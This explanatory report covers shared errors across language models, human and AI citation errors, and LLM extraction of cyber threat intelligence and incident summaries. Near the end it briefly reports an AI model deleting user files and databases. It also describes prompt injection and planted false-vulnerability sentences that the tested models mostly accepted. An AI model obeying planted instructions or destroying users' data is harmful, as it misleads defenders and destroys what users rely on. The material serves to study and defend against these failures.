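Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

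| Set of models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more errors than others. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

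Overlapping training text is a likely reason for the shared errors, but the study did not test it. Models may also share errors because some wrong options are tempting. People would fall for those options too, so random choice is a low standard of comparison. Some of the answers marked as correct may be mistaken too. The study would then count a shared error when good models agreed on the right answer, which might explain part of the pattern among accurate models.

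Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about four questions and will choose the same wrong answer by chance on one or two of those. An answer they agree on is then wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so both are wrong on 12, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then wrong 9% of the time. That is lower than the 20% error rate for one model alone, but more than four times the rate a team would expect if it assumed the errors were independent.

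Adding more models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

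Researchers have found the same problem in panels of models that judge other models' work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A common formula shows how nine votes can shrink to two. If every pair of *n* votes has the same correlation *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

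independent votes. Nine votes are worth two when *r* is about 0.44.

Shared errors also weaken support checkers, since most of them are models. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that a grader gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The questions were multiple-choice. Two models writing freely are probably less likely to invent the same patch or football match, but they may be more likely to share an overgeneralisation or an omission, which can come from a shared writing habit rather than a random guess.

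### When AI text becomes a source

AI can also create the loop itself. A model writes a web page, a search engine lists it, and an assistant cites it in an answer. The reader sees a link, which looks like evidence from outside the model. If someone then publishes the answer, the next assistant has two pages to cite. It is hard to measure how often this happens because many pages aren't labeled to show whether a model wrote them.

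The reporting on the ransomware paper includes a small example. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* lists Google's AI Overview, the summary Google's model writes above search results, alongside the paper's human critics. Techzine describes AI Overview as a tool that automatically checks information, and reports that AI Overview found no evidence for the percentage.

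The summary was right that the figure lacked evidence. But AI Overview draws on web pages, which by then included Beaumont's criticism. If the summary drew on that criticism, Techzine counted Beaumont twice. In September, when most pages on the subject repeated the 80% figure, AI Overview might have confirmed it.

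## Citation errors in research, before and after AI

The withdrawn ransomware paper cited government advisories that did not mention AI. This is a quotation error, a citation to a real work that does not support the claim attached to it. Researchers made such errors long before chatbots existed. Because scientific papers list their sources, other researchers could count these errors, and their counts give a human baseline for judging AI.

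### How often people misquote a source

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that compared claims in medical papers with the works cited for them. The studies covered about 32,000 quotations, meaning any claims with a citation, with or without quotation marks. About 17% of the quotations had an error, and 8% had a major error, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all.

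The first of these studies, from 1985, has examples of both kinds. In a minor error, one author wrote "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another made a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited works that did not mention the syndrome.

The same two researchers had pooled 28 studies ten years earlier. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the overall error rate at 25% and major errors at 12%. The overall rate was higher than in the newer paper because the 2015 analysis mostly divided errors by the number of references, whereas the newer one divides them by the number of quotations, and authors cite the average reference about 1.6 times. If a paper has 50 references, cites them 78 times and gets 13 of those citations wrong, it has 26 errors per 100 references, but only 17% of its quotations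 are wrong. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies in the new way, they also got 17%, and they found no improvement since the 1980s.

The true error rate may be higher. It was 13% in the 22 studies for which Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, and 21.5% in the other 24. Rates also vary widely between individual studies, partly because deciding what counts as a minor error takes judgment. In one study that measured agreement between two raters, they agreed on minor errors only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The 8% rate for major errors is therefore the better figure to compare with AI.

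### Citing without reading

Some authors misquote a source because they never opened it. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read before you cite!*, estimated how often authors cite papers they haven't read by studying misprints in citations to a famous physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one appeared 78 times. It is hard to believe that 78 people made the same slip independently, so most must have copied the reference from someone else's list.

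As a first estimate, Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that the 45 authors who made a new misprint had read the paper and that the 151 who repeated one had not:

share of readers ≈ distinct misprints ÷ all misprints = 45 ÷ 196 = 23%

They then built a model in which each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work. With probability *R* the author reads the original, and otherwise the author copies the reference along with any misprint in it. In both cases the author may add a new misprint. If *N* citations contain *T* misprints, of which *D* are distinct, the model gives

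*R* = (*D* ÷ *T*) × (*N* − *T*) ÷ (*N* − *D*)

For the physics paper this is 22%. Allowing for the time misprints take to build up lowers it to 17%, so they settled on about 20%.

The weak point is the assumption that people who copy a reference have not read the work. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that anyone who used a faulty reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. But a physicist could read the paper in a library and, a year later, copy the reference from a colleague's list to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury define a "reader" as someone who took the reference from the original or another trusted source, so the 20% describes how people compile reference lists. A later paper, *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011), used misprints in citations to twelve papers and concluded that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other lists, which is a more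 modest claim than saying they don't read the work.

Their argument against coincidence also contains a mistake. They count 10,000 ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong, but there are only 36 (four positions, each with nine wrong digits). Some repeated misprints could therefore be coincidences, which would make the share of readers higher. Coincidence still can't explain the misprint that appeared 78 times. Even if all 196 misprints had one wrong digit and the 36 possibilities were equally likely, each would have appeared about five times.

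An author who copies a reference from another paper has often copied the claim as well. If the first author to cite a study overstated its findings, everyone who copies from that author repeats the overstatement and attributes it to the original study. Someone who takes a claim from an AI summary and cites the paper named there also copies both the claim and the reference, and readers cannot tell from the reference list that this happened.

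### A protein in muscle

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced one medical claim through every paper that discussed it. The claim is that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg found 242 papers and 675 citations between them, and classified each citation by whether it supported the claim.

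Ten of the papers that drew citations contained original data on the question. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim. The other six weakened or contradicted it, including two from that same laboratory. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these data. Nobody had refuted the critical papers, and later authors mostly ignored them.

Greenberg named the ways in which citations had misled readers:

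| Distortion | What authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | One laboratory never cited its own conflicting data, though it cited other data on the protein 104 times |
| Amplification | Cite reviews and other papers that have no data on the claim | 95% of all chains of citations ran through four reviews by one research group |
| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited a study as support, although it had found no protein in three of five patients and little in the other two |
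| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" became "precedes" |
| Dead-end citation | Cite a paper that does not address the claim | 9 of the 37 citations for the idea that the protein appears before other damage |
| Back-door invention | Cite a short conference abstract as if it were a full paper | 17 citations to 12 such abstracts |

By 2007, a reader could follow 220,553 different chains of citations supporting the claim. The number is so large because every new review adds a chain for each route that already leads through the papers it cites. The evidence still came from four papers by one laboratory. The chains repeat that evidence without adding to it, much like the copied reports that the water utility's manager might count as confirmation.

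Greenberg also ran the network through an algorithm like those search engines use to find authoritative pages. None of the six critical papers made the top ten. When he simulated a literature in which authors who cited supportive work also cited critical work, five of the six became authorities. An AI research tool that prioritises heavily cited papers would probably have selected the supportive ones too, and could have summarised them faithfully.

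He did not test whether the protein is in the muscle, so the claim could be true despite the way it spread. He also chose the claim himself, and one case cannot show how many medical beliefs have a similar history. But such distortions affected funding decisions. Eight of the nine successful grant applications he obtained from the US National Institutes of Health contained biased or invented support for the claim.

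### The letter on opioid addiction

In 1980, two researchers in Boston published a five-sentence letter in The New England Journal of Medicine. They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic, and found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

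*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 later publications that cited the letter. Other letters the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608, 72% used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Citations rose markedly after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in the mid-1990s. Doctors were then deciding whether to prescribe opioids for months or years to people at home with chronic pain, a group about which the letter contained no evidence.

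Most of these authors invented nothing. The 11,882 patients and the four cases are in the letter, so someone who checked only the numbers would have found them correct. Leaving out "hospitalized" caused the harm, because it let authors apply the result to people nobody had studied. Some went much further, including one quoted by CBS News who wrote that "this pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction".

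Accounts of the mistake can also introduce new ones. *The opioid epidemic*, a review article about opioids and the brain, describes the letter's influence and says that only four patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital". The letter mentions no follow-up after discharge, so this version makes the evidence look stronger than it was.

Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors, but they counted citations and did not measure what doctors read or prescribed. They also point out that the manufacturer of OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. Because the company was spreading the same message, it is hard to say how much the letter mattered.

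### References to works that do not exist

Before AI, authors rarely had a reason to invent a reference, since they could misquote a real one just as easily. Language models invent references without any intention to deceive. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a study in which researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated. Of the rest, 45% had errors, often a wrong DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication.

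Some of these references now appear in published work. In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, or about 1.1% of the total (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). Three or more reviewers had approved each paper. One reference named its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". GPTZero sells software that finds such references, so it gains from publicity about them, but it published all 100 for others to check.

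The conference's board replied that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. In the statement, quoted in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), the board suggested that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. This is plausible for those of the 100 that combine a real title with the wrong authors. Like Simkin and Roychowdhury's misprints, an invented co-author would then show that nobody compared the reference with the original, though the citing authors may still have read it.

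Invented references are still uncommon but have become more frequent. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Naddaf and Quill put the share of affected papers at about 0.3% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

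For research in general, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that checks citations, to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 of them had at least one reference to an apparently non-existent work. If the rate of 65 in the whole sample held for all seven million or so scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. They probably missed some because they checked only those 100 by hand, though a few of the untraceable references may be human mistakes.

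#### How easy are they to catch?

A reference to a non-existent work should be easy to catch, because a person can look up the title and authors without understanding the subject. Checking thousands of papers by machine is harder. Of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's software ranked as most suspicious, 22 turned out to have genuine references. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 of them.

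In the most striking false alarm, İlter reported in January 2026 that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. He withdrew the result in November. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) explains that his software had read the references from PDF files and broken the DOIs by picking up stray text at the end. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Working from the original source files, he found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. Any accurate summary of the January version would therefore have repeated a rate more than a hundred times too high.

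The 13 real cases also show what automatic checks miss. Nine combined parts of real publications. Two of those had the correct identifier for the work they distorted, so a program that only tested the link would have approved them. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. İlter found the rest by reading the entries and reviewing verdicts that an AI assistant had prepared. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, which suggests that a team that finds one invented reference should check all the others in the same document.

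#### Official and commercial reports

Reports for governments and companies usually get no peer review, and people may act on them sooner than on a conference paper. In May 2025, the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The Washington Post found that some of the web addresses in the report's notes contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the commission issued a corrected version.

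NOTUS also spoke to researchers whose real studies the commission had misdescribed. One had studied college students, but the report cited her work as evidence about children. Removing the seven invented studies would not have fixed this error, and a program that checks only whether a cited work exists would not have caught it.

KPMG, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms, made similar errors in an October 2025 report on how companies use AI agents. According to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI*, GPTZero found that only 5 of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 were garbled versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague or flawed to identify. The most damaging errors were false claims in the text about how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations used AI. KPMG withdrew the report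 after they objected, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*.

GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", in which people and AI systems repeat a consulting firm's false claims because they trust its name (The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*). Even a faithful summary of the KPMG report would have repeated its false claims, with a working link to a well-known firm.

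### Real sources that do not support the claim

AI research tools search the web and attach links to their answers, so most of their references exist. A reader may stop checking once a link opens, but judging whether the page supports the sentence that cites it requires understanding both. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* also treats errors of content as harder for people to detect than errors in names and dates.

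Two projects from 2025 measured citation errors in AI tools. In one, Kevin Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, which uses a model to judge whether the cited sources support each statement in an AI answer. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions and had doctors confirm a sample of the judgments. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

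Narayanan Venkit and colleagues applied a similar method, DeepTRACE, to AI search engines and to "deep research" tools, which read many pages and write a long report. Between 40% and 80% of the citations supported the statements they were attached to, depending on the system. Long reports with many links were not reliably better supported than short answers.

The closest human equivalent to GPT-4o's 30% is the 8% of quotations in medical papers that contain major errors. Both figures concern single statements about medicine that the cited source does not support, and GPT-4o's rate is nearly four times as high. The comparison is imperfect because the medical papers had been through peer review, whereas GPT-4o answered in seconds, and because people judged the papers while a model judged the answers. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and newer ones may be closer to the human rate or better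 than it.

Most other comparisons do not work because the figures measure different things. Nearly half of GPT-4o's answers had at least one unsupported statement, but that is a rate per answer, while the 8% rate of major errors in medical papers is per citation. If a medical paper makes 78 citations and each has an 8% chance of a major error, the chance that it contains at least one is over 99%. The human authors look worse on that measure only because their papers are longer. Nor does AI prove more accurate because 1.1% of NeurIPS papers had invented references while 17% of medical quotations had errors. The first is a share of papers, the second is a share of quotations, and they concern different errors.

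The figures for human error were also measured under conditions that no longer exist. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI. Future studies will find errors in papers whose authors used AI to search, write or check, and it will often be impossible to tell whether the author or the AI made them.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers whose findings turn out to be unreliable, for instance because of fraud or a serious mistake. A retracted paper usually stays online with a notice, and people go on citing it. Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, tracked citations of a 2005 report on a trial of omega-3 supplements, which a journal retracted in 2008 because an author had falsified data. They could examine the text of 112 papers that cited the report after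 its retraction, and 107 of them did not mention the retraction.

A reference to a retracted paper can pass both of the checks described so far, because the paper exists and may fully support the claim. The reader also needs the retraction notice, which was published later, much as the analysts who reused a fabricator's report on Iraq needed a warning that nobody had attached to it.

Models can miss retraction notices too. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small ChatGPT model, to assess the quality of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had other known problems. They asked about each article 30 times, and none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. A tool that can search is more likely to find the notice, but it may instead retrieve an early copy of the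 paper from a site that never added one.

A program can look up retractions in a database, unlike quotation errors. Naddaf and Quill describe several tools that do this, including one that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac helped develop for French scientists. The lookup finds only papers retracted by that day, so a team that keeps its AI summaries has to recheck the old ones.

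## AI summaries of cyber threats and of incident reports

In computer security, software sometimes acts on a claim that nobody has read. For example, an AI model might pick an internet address out of a report on an attack, and another program might copy it into a firewall's list. The firewall then blocks that address. Someone reading a misquoted paper has a chance to notice the error, but in this case nobody sees the claim before the firewall acts on it.

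### From a report to a blocked address

Most reports on attacks contain the same few kinds of item, and security software has a use for each.

| Item | What it looks like | What software may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The name of a group, such as APT41 | Raise the priority of alerts that fit the group's habits |
| Method | A technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods | Set off an alert when it sees the technique |
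| Vulnerability | A CVE number, which identifies one known flaw in a product | Move the patch for that flaw up the queue |
| Traces | Internet addresses, domain names and file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) | Block the address or quarantine the file |

Indicators of compromise are the traces that an attack leaves behind. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these indicators become patch recommendations, detection rules and firewall settings.

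In a fully automated system, software, not an analyst, decides which items to trust. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* that the software may keep only the items in which the model has high confidence. The system then keeps false items if the model is overconfident and discards true ones if it is underconfident.

### Which mistake costs more

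*A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a paper on AI in security operations centres, compares models with the kind of rule that copies every address and hash it finds. Such a rule can't miss an indicator of an attack, so a model can beat it only by leaving out the addresses and hashes that aren't indicators.

How much to leave out depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that an item is correct, *F* the cost of acting on a false item and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one, acting is worthwhile when

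*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

At the fictional water utility, blocking an unknown foreign address by mistake might cost £100 in staff time, while letting an attacker in costs £50,000. The utility should therefore block the address if there is more than a 0.2% chance that it is malicious. But if the address belongs to the company that runs the utility's billing system, a mistaken block might cost £25,000, and the threshold rises to 33%.

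*From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, a blog post by the security company SentinelOne, draws a similar distinction between domains that attackers set up themselves and legitimate websites they broke into. The extracted records it describes include a field for this. Defenders can block an attacker's own domain outright, but for a hacked website SentinelOne prefers measures that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a single page. If the field wrongly labels a hacked website as the attackers' own, defenders could block the whole site and cut off staff who need it.

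Staff usually notice a false block quickly because something stops working, but a missed vulnerability gives no sign until somebody exploits it. False items can also cause misses, since every irrelevant vulnerability at the top of the patching queue delays the patch for a real one.

### How well models read full reports

Tests of extraction use two measures. Precision, which resembles faithfulness, is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, which resembles completeness, is the share of the items a model should have extracted that it did.

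Mezzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports, which averaged about 3,000 words. Without examples or extra training, the three models scored as follows.

| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (attacker and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerability | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of entry | 53–68% | 74–83% |

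About a third of the vulnerabilities that the models listed were wrong, and the models missed at least a tenth of those they should have found. Earlier papers had reported precision of 83% to 89%, but on single sentences or paragraphs. Mezzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of real reports, which often mention other attackers and older attacks as background. This is plausible, but the earlier papers also used different models and material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

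They also conclude that giving a model examples or training it further does not seem to help, but their results don't fully support this. Examples raised precision on vulnerabilities by six or seven points for all three models. Further training raised Gemini's precision on methods of entry from 68% to 89%, but lowered its precision on attackers from 89% to 80%. A team would have to test each kind of item separately.

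*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Microsoft researchers built from the daily work of professional analysts. They ran it on GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models they had trained further on security data. Precision was 69% to 88% for traces of an attack, such as addresses, but only 18% to 35% for ATT&CK techniques, and the models found less than a quarter of the techniques that human experts had marked. A model can copy an address from the report, but it often has to infer a technique from a description of what the attackers did.

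In one case, a model mistook a commit ID, which identifies a version of a program's source code, for a file hash. The two can look identical. A blocking rule based on the commit ID would probably match no file and do no harm, but an analyst could spend an afternoon searching for it. In another case, the model gave the correct code for a technique but the wrong name. The error would mislead a person who reads the name but wouldn't affect software that reads only the code.

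The models did better at choosing which articles deserved an analyst's time, although Chen and colleagues emphasise the models' low precision (below 40%). The published rates are consistent with GPT-4o accepting 98 of 99 relevant articles and 175 irrelevant ones. If the test covered all 488 articles in the collection, analysts would have had to read only 273 and would have missed one relevant article. That is a useful reduction in work, provided somebody reads the 273 articles.

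A later survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), calls this performance "adequate" and consistent with another study's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.94. Whether the performance is adequate is a matter of opinion, but it is not consistent with 0.94, because none of the four models reached an F1 above 0.56 on this task.

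#### Confidence and repeated runs

Mezzi and colleagues asked each model for the same items ten times. For extraction, the ranges they calculated for the average scores were at most 0.03 wide, which is less alarming than their description of the models as inconsistent. But the average can stay the same even when individual answers change. If a model lists one correct vulnerability in one run and a different correct one in the next, its score is the same, but the utility patches a different flaw.

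They measured confidence only for GPT-4o, using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For vulnerabilities the error was 0.28. If the whole gap was overconfidence, items that the model was 90% sure of would typically have been right about 62% of the time. Giving GPT-4o examples made its list of vulnerabilities more accurate but raised the calibration error to 0.35, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed that the model's confidence had become less reliable.

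SentinelOne's researchers found that models sometimes gave a different label when run again on the same report, even at a temperature of zero. They measured this on reports so vague that human experts accepted more than one label. They therefore let their models answer "None" when a report lacks evidence, which avoids forced guesses but loses information if a model answers "None" too often.

### What newer models have changed

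Meng and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and other models on a wide range of threat-intelligence tasks. For the general-purpose models, they attributed failures to contradictory information in about 36% of all cases, to unfamiliar threats or settings in 34%, and to misleading associations in 20%. A case can count towards more than one category. Disagreement between reports was the most common single problem (25%), and old advice that conflicted with new evidence was also common (18%). In one example, an agent combined several reports on the same incident and blamed two different groups for it.

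Humans inspected only a small part of the output. For tasks with no fixed answer, Meng and colleagues began by measuring how closely the model's wording matched a reference text, which may have counted some correct but unusually worded answers as failures.

SentinelOne tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) on reports with 343 indicators. Human analysts took an average of 41 minutes per report, and the models took 3.3 minutes. SentinelOne reports a speed-up of more than 18 times, although 41 ÷ 3.3 is about 12. The higher figure is presumably an average of the models' separate speed-ups. Neither figure includes time for a person to check the result, and SentinelOne acknowledges that the faster results are somewhat less complete and correct. Models missed indicators in dense tables, for instance, and the software skipped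 any text inside images.

SentinelOne also scored how well the models reconstructed whole attacks, step by step. A record gets a higher "Correctness Score" if it has no loops or loose ends and uses real ATT&CK codes. The score has the same weakness as the utility's tidy form, because a record could score perfectly while describing an attack that isn't in the report.

The most recent test, *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026), used almost the same reports as Mezzi and colleagues. It tested two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol. For vulnerabilities, GPT-6.1-Sol had a recall of 90% and a precision of 6%. Qian counted every vulnerability a model listed, and GLM-5.3-Flash listed 15 on average, but the answer key contained only the main ones, at most two per report. This scoring lowers precision, so the 6% doesn't mean that models have become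 ten times worse since GPT-4o.

Qian then had two other AI models sort a sample of the extracted items, with a third to settle disagreements. Weighted to represent all the items, the sample contained:

- 66% that the report mentions only as background
- 20% that are relevant but missing from the answer key
- 10% that are correct
- 1% that the report does not support at all

Qian presents these figures as shares of the false items, but they include the correct items, so they must be shares of everything extracted. Either way, these models hardly ever invented a vulnerability. When they erred, they usually failed to distinguish a vulnerability the attacker used from one the report mentions in passing.

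A support checker that only tests whether a vulnerability appears in the report will pass almost every false item. To catch them, it has to test whether, according to the report, these attackers used the vulnerability in this attack.

Paying for a stronger model made little difference, as GPT-6.1-Sol scored about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash on attackers. The models' stated confidence was typically between 80% and over 90%, regardless of the quality of the answer. A better guide was how often an item appeared across five runs of the extraction. In a simulation, reviewing the top 20% of vulnerabilities ranked by this count caught 96% of the correct ones. The same ranking failed for attackers, where 11 of the top 13 items were wrong.

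### Incident summaries at Google

Security teams read about attacks on other organisations and also write reports on their own incidents for managers, auditors and lawyers. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that analysts spend a lot of time on these reports and that some teams have tried using AI to write them.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI-written incident summaries at Google, with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash was given everything in each incident's file except the final summary and wrote a new one. Analysts then read the file and compared the AI summary with the one a colleague had written at the time, without being told which was which.

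In 211 comparisons, analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They criticised the AI summary for factual errors in 42% of comparisons and for missing details in 35%. For malware, they complained of missing details 62% of the time. Several analysts saw each summary, so these are percentages of comparisons, not of summaries.

Some of the errors were subtle. One AI summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the first stage had already run. Others were fabrications, such as a statement that the team was working with the manufacturer. Google's prompt may have encouraged both kinds of error. It limited summaries to two or three sentences without technical words, which leaves little room for detail. It also required the model to cover how staff resolved the incident and what happens next, even if the file didn't include this, though it did include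 an instruction to stick to the facts.

Analysts praised the AI summary for its completeness in 41% of comparisons, often because the human author had left something out. But they noticed factual errors in the human summaries only 4% of the time.

The results improved when people edited the AI's drafts. Two analysts who had not taken part before compared 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the human summary in 11%. The editors changed about a quarter of a typical draft, and 59% of the drafts needed at least one factual correction. The editors found editing easier than starting from scratch in 48% of cases and harder in 17%.

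It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the AI. The original writers produced their summaries during normal work, perhaps in a hurry, whereas the editors were study participants asked for a complete and accurate summary. Participants also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions, but the final comparison left these out. Including them could have separated the benefit of the AI draft from that of a careful second look. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance.

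One analyst also valued writing summaries because "it forces me to zoom out of the details". Writing the summary was a chance to check that the investigation had answered its original questions. A team that automates the summary would need to do that check at another point.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was small even by 2024 standards, and a current model would probably make fewer factual errors. The need for human details may last longer, because a model can only summarise what the investigators wrote down.

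### Planted reports and instructions

Mezzi and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, arguing that models cause enough security problems without them. But the people that threat intelligence describes have good reasons to interfere with it. A false report could blame another group for an attack, make defenders block a harmless company, or cast doubt on a true warning. Meng and colleagues note that threat intelligence draws on social media and web forums as well as official databases, so an attacker could get false material into a digest without tampering with a trusted company's report.

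An attacker can also plant instructions for the AI model in a page it will summarize, such as to leave something out of the summary. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A person reading the page would ignore the instruction or might never see it.

Comparing the summary with its source can reveal that a model followed an instruction planted in the source, but the team needs independent evidence to detect a planted report.

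In 45 test cases, Qian added a single sentence that tied a false vulnerability to the attack, and the two cheap models accepted it 96% and 100% of the time. A human reader with only the report might have believed the sentence too. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also listed the false vulnerability in 27% of cases when the sentence explicitly called it unrelated, compared with 4.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The models assigned about the same confidence to false vulnerabilities as to true ones, so a filter based on confidence would not have caught them. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol.

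*ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) proposes a partial defence. Several specialised models suggest which techniques a report describes, and the system then weighs arguments for and against each suggestion. When the researchers added conflicting or manipulated text, the system's precision fell about half as much as that of leading models, including GPT-5.5, used without this procedure. The system still takes its evidence from the document, so a consistent and well-written false report could go undetected.

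### Databases of AI incidents

AI safety researchers and policymakers use databases of past incidents to learn how AI systems fail. Some of these databases now contain AI-written summaries, including a summary of the police case in Birmingham.

The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories about AI and classifies them. In its entry *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, both the description and the reasoning are labelled "AI generated". The entry is right that Copilot produced false information and that the chief constable apologised, but it differs from the official findings on other points.

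| OECD entry | Official findings |
|---|---|
| The police used Copilot "to draft a report" | Copilot was the origin of some claims, including the match that never took place. Neither inquiry describes it as the author of the report |
| The report led to the ban on visiting fans | The advisory group recommended the ban on 16 October 2025. The police wrote the report for a meeting on 24 October |
| The AI errors prompted an official review | The home secretary commissioned the chief inspector's review on 31 October. The force did not admit using Copilot until January |

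How to read the last row depends on which review the entry refers to, because the police complaints body opened a separate investigation in January. The order of events in the second row is clearer and affects the classification. The monitor counts the case as an incident because it says Copilot's malfunction "directly led to harm", namely the ban. Copilot may have influenced the ban through an earlier letter, but the inquiries established nothing close to a direct link.

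The monitor's model seems to work from news coverage, so an entry can repeat a news story's mistakes. In OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), the reasoning begins with what "the article explicitly states". The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's information as its official view, but a researcher who downloads a table of incidents could easily overlook the warning.

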